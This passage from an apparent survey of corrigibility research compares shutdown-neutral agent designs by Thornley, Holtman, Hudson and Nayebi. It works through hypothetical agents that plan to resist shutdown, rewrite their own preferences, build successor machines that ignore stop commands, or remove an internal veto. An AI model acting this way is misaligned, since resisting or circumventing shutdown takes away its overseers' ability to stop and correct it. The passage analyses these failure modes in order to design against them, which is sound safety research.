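The agent allows shutdown, because this is equally good in a short life and better in a long one. Now suppose a coin toss comes first. On heads the agent faces this choice, and on tails it has a long life and earns 1. Before the toss, a plan to allow shutdown on heads gives average earnings in a long life of

(0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.6 = 1.83,

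and a plan to resist gives

(0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.9 = 2.78.

A short life earns 1 under either plan. So before the toss the agent wants to resist shutdown if the coin lands heads, but after heads it will want to allow shutdown. The agent is dynamically inconsistent, and it can gain by its own standards if it rewrites its preferences before the toss.

Thornley calls this a concern. He expects such rewriting to be difficult and to take a lot of resources, and he thinks the agent would use the method that takes the fewest, which people would probably notice. He adds that rewriting itself to shut down immediately on all but the very best news would be at or near the agent's best option, and that this would do little harm.

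Resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it, seems to weaken these replies. An agent capable of it can decide before the toss to resist on heads and then do so, without rewriting anything. Thornley's defence against money pumps needs an agent that can bind itself, but his answer to managing the news assumes that the agent loses something by doing so. Designers would have to train the agent to stick to plans that avoid money pumps without also training it to stick to a plan to resist on heads.

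Thornley's main point about successors is that an agent that wants help can easily copy itself, and the copies will be neutral too. To make a capable helper that isn't neutral, the agent would probably have to train one, and it would then face its own problem of getting the helper to do what it wants. Thornley thinks people could watch for such training more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

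This is reassuring about helpers that the agent makes from itself, but less so about simpler machines. The earlier agent makes 1 paperclip in a short life or 3 in a long one. Suppose it can give up one paperclip to build a machine that ignores stop commands and makes 5 more after the agent's shutdown. If the agent values those too, the totals rise to 5 and 7. Building the machine yields more paperclips in either length of life, so a neutral agent builds it. If the agent values only what happens before its shutdown, it has no such reason to build the machine, so designers would have to decide which outcomes count.

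An agent can also accidentally make itself hard to stop. Thornley describes one that builds a paperclip factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of the only stop button. He recommends giving people several ways to stop the agent, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

### Vetoes and a reversed order

The AI with two subagents treats successors the way it treats the valve. Suppose a successor without a stop routine is worth 101 to the subagent that plans on no signal and −1,000 to the one that plans on a signal. The second subagent vetoes this successor because it prefers the default, which it values at −10. A successor with the routine is worth 100 to the first subagent and 0 to the second, and both prefer it to the default.

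However, the veto guarantees only that the second subagent does no worse than the default. That subagent would still prefer a successor that did 9 units of damage after a signal to the default, and whether the AI built a safer one would depend on how the two subagents bargained.

A commenter worried that the AI might copy itself without the part that reads the button, since each subagent is already certain what the button will show. One of the designers answered that this certainty makes both subagents want an accurate reading, because each expects the button to favour it and so expects to lose from an error. Another commenter thought the subagents might try to destroy each other before anybody presses the button, to get rid of the veto. The designers assume they can prevent this.

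Two other designs need changes to cover successors. Holtman's later planner edits only the button's effect on the planner itself, so it would probably prefer a successor that ignores the button, as his earlier agent does without the second penalty. Hudson's basic transformation scores actions as if the agent refused updates, so the agent has no reason to build successors that accept them. He proposes a modified version that also covers any agents a corrigible agent creates.

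Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist, proposed in 2025 to reverse the priorities of the layered agent, which looks at what happens after a signal only to break ties. He splits the agent's reward into five parts, ranked from most to least important: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. The weights are finite, but far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a violation higher on the list. An agent with these priorities plans for the signal, so it isn't an as-if planner. At the pumping station, it would service the valve and include the stop routine in its successors, even if doing so lost a whole shift's pumping.

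A strict version of this order would lead to the endless checking that Soares and colleagues warn about. Suppose each inspection of the valve reduces pumping by one unit and reduces the expected damage from a stop by less than the previous inspection did. If avoiding damage always comes first, the agent never stops inspecting. To avoid this, the designers have to choose how much weight to give damage relative to pumping. If damage has a weight of 10,000 and pumping a weight of 1, the agent stops when another inspection would reduce expected damage by less than 0.0001 units.

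Nayebi proves that his guarantees extend over many steps to agents that create other agents, with a limited probability of failure if the agent has learned its rewards imperfectly. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate the guarantees, but people can check whether it will do so within a fixed number of steps.
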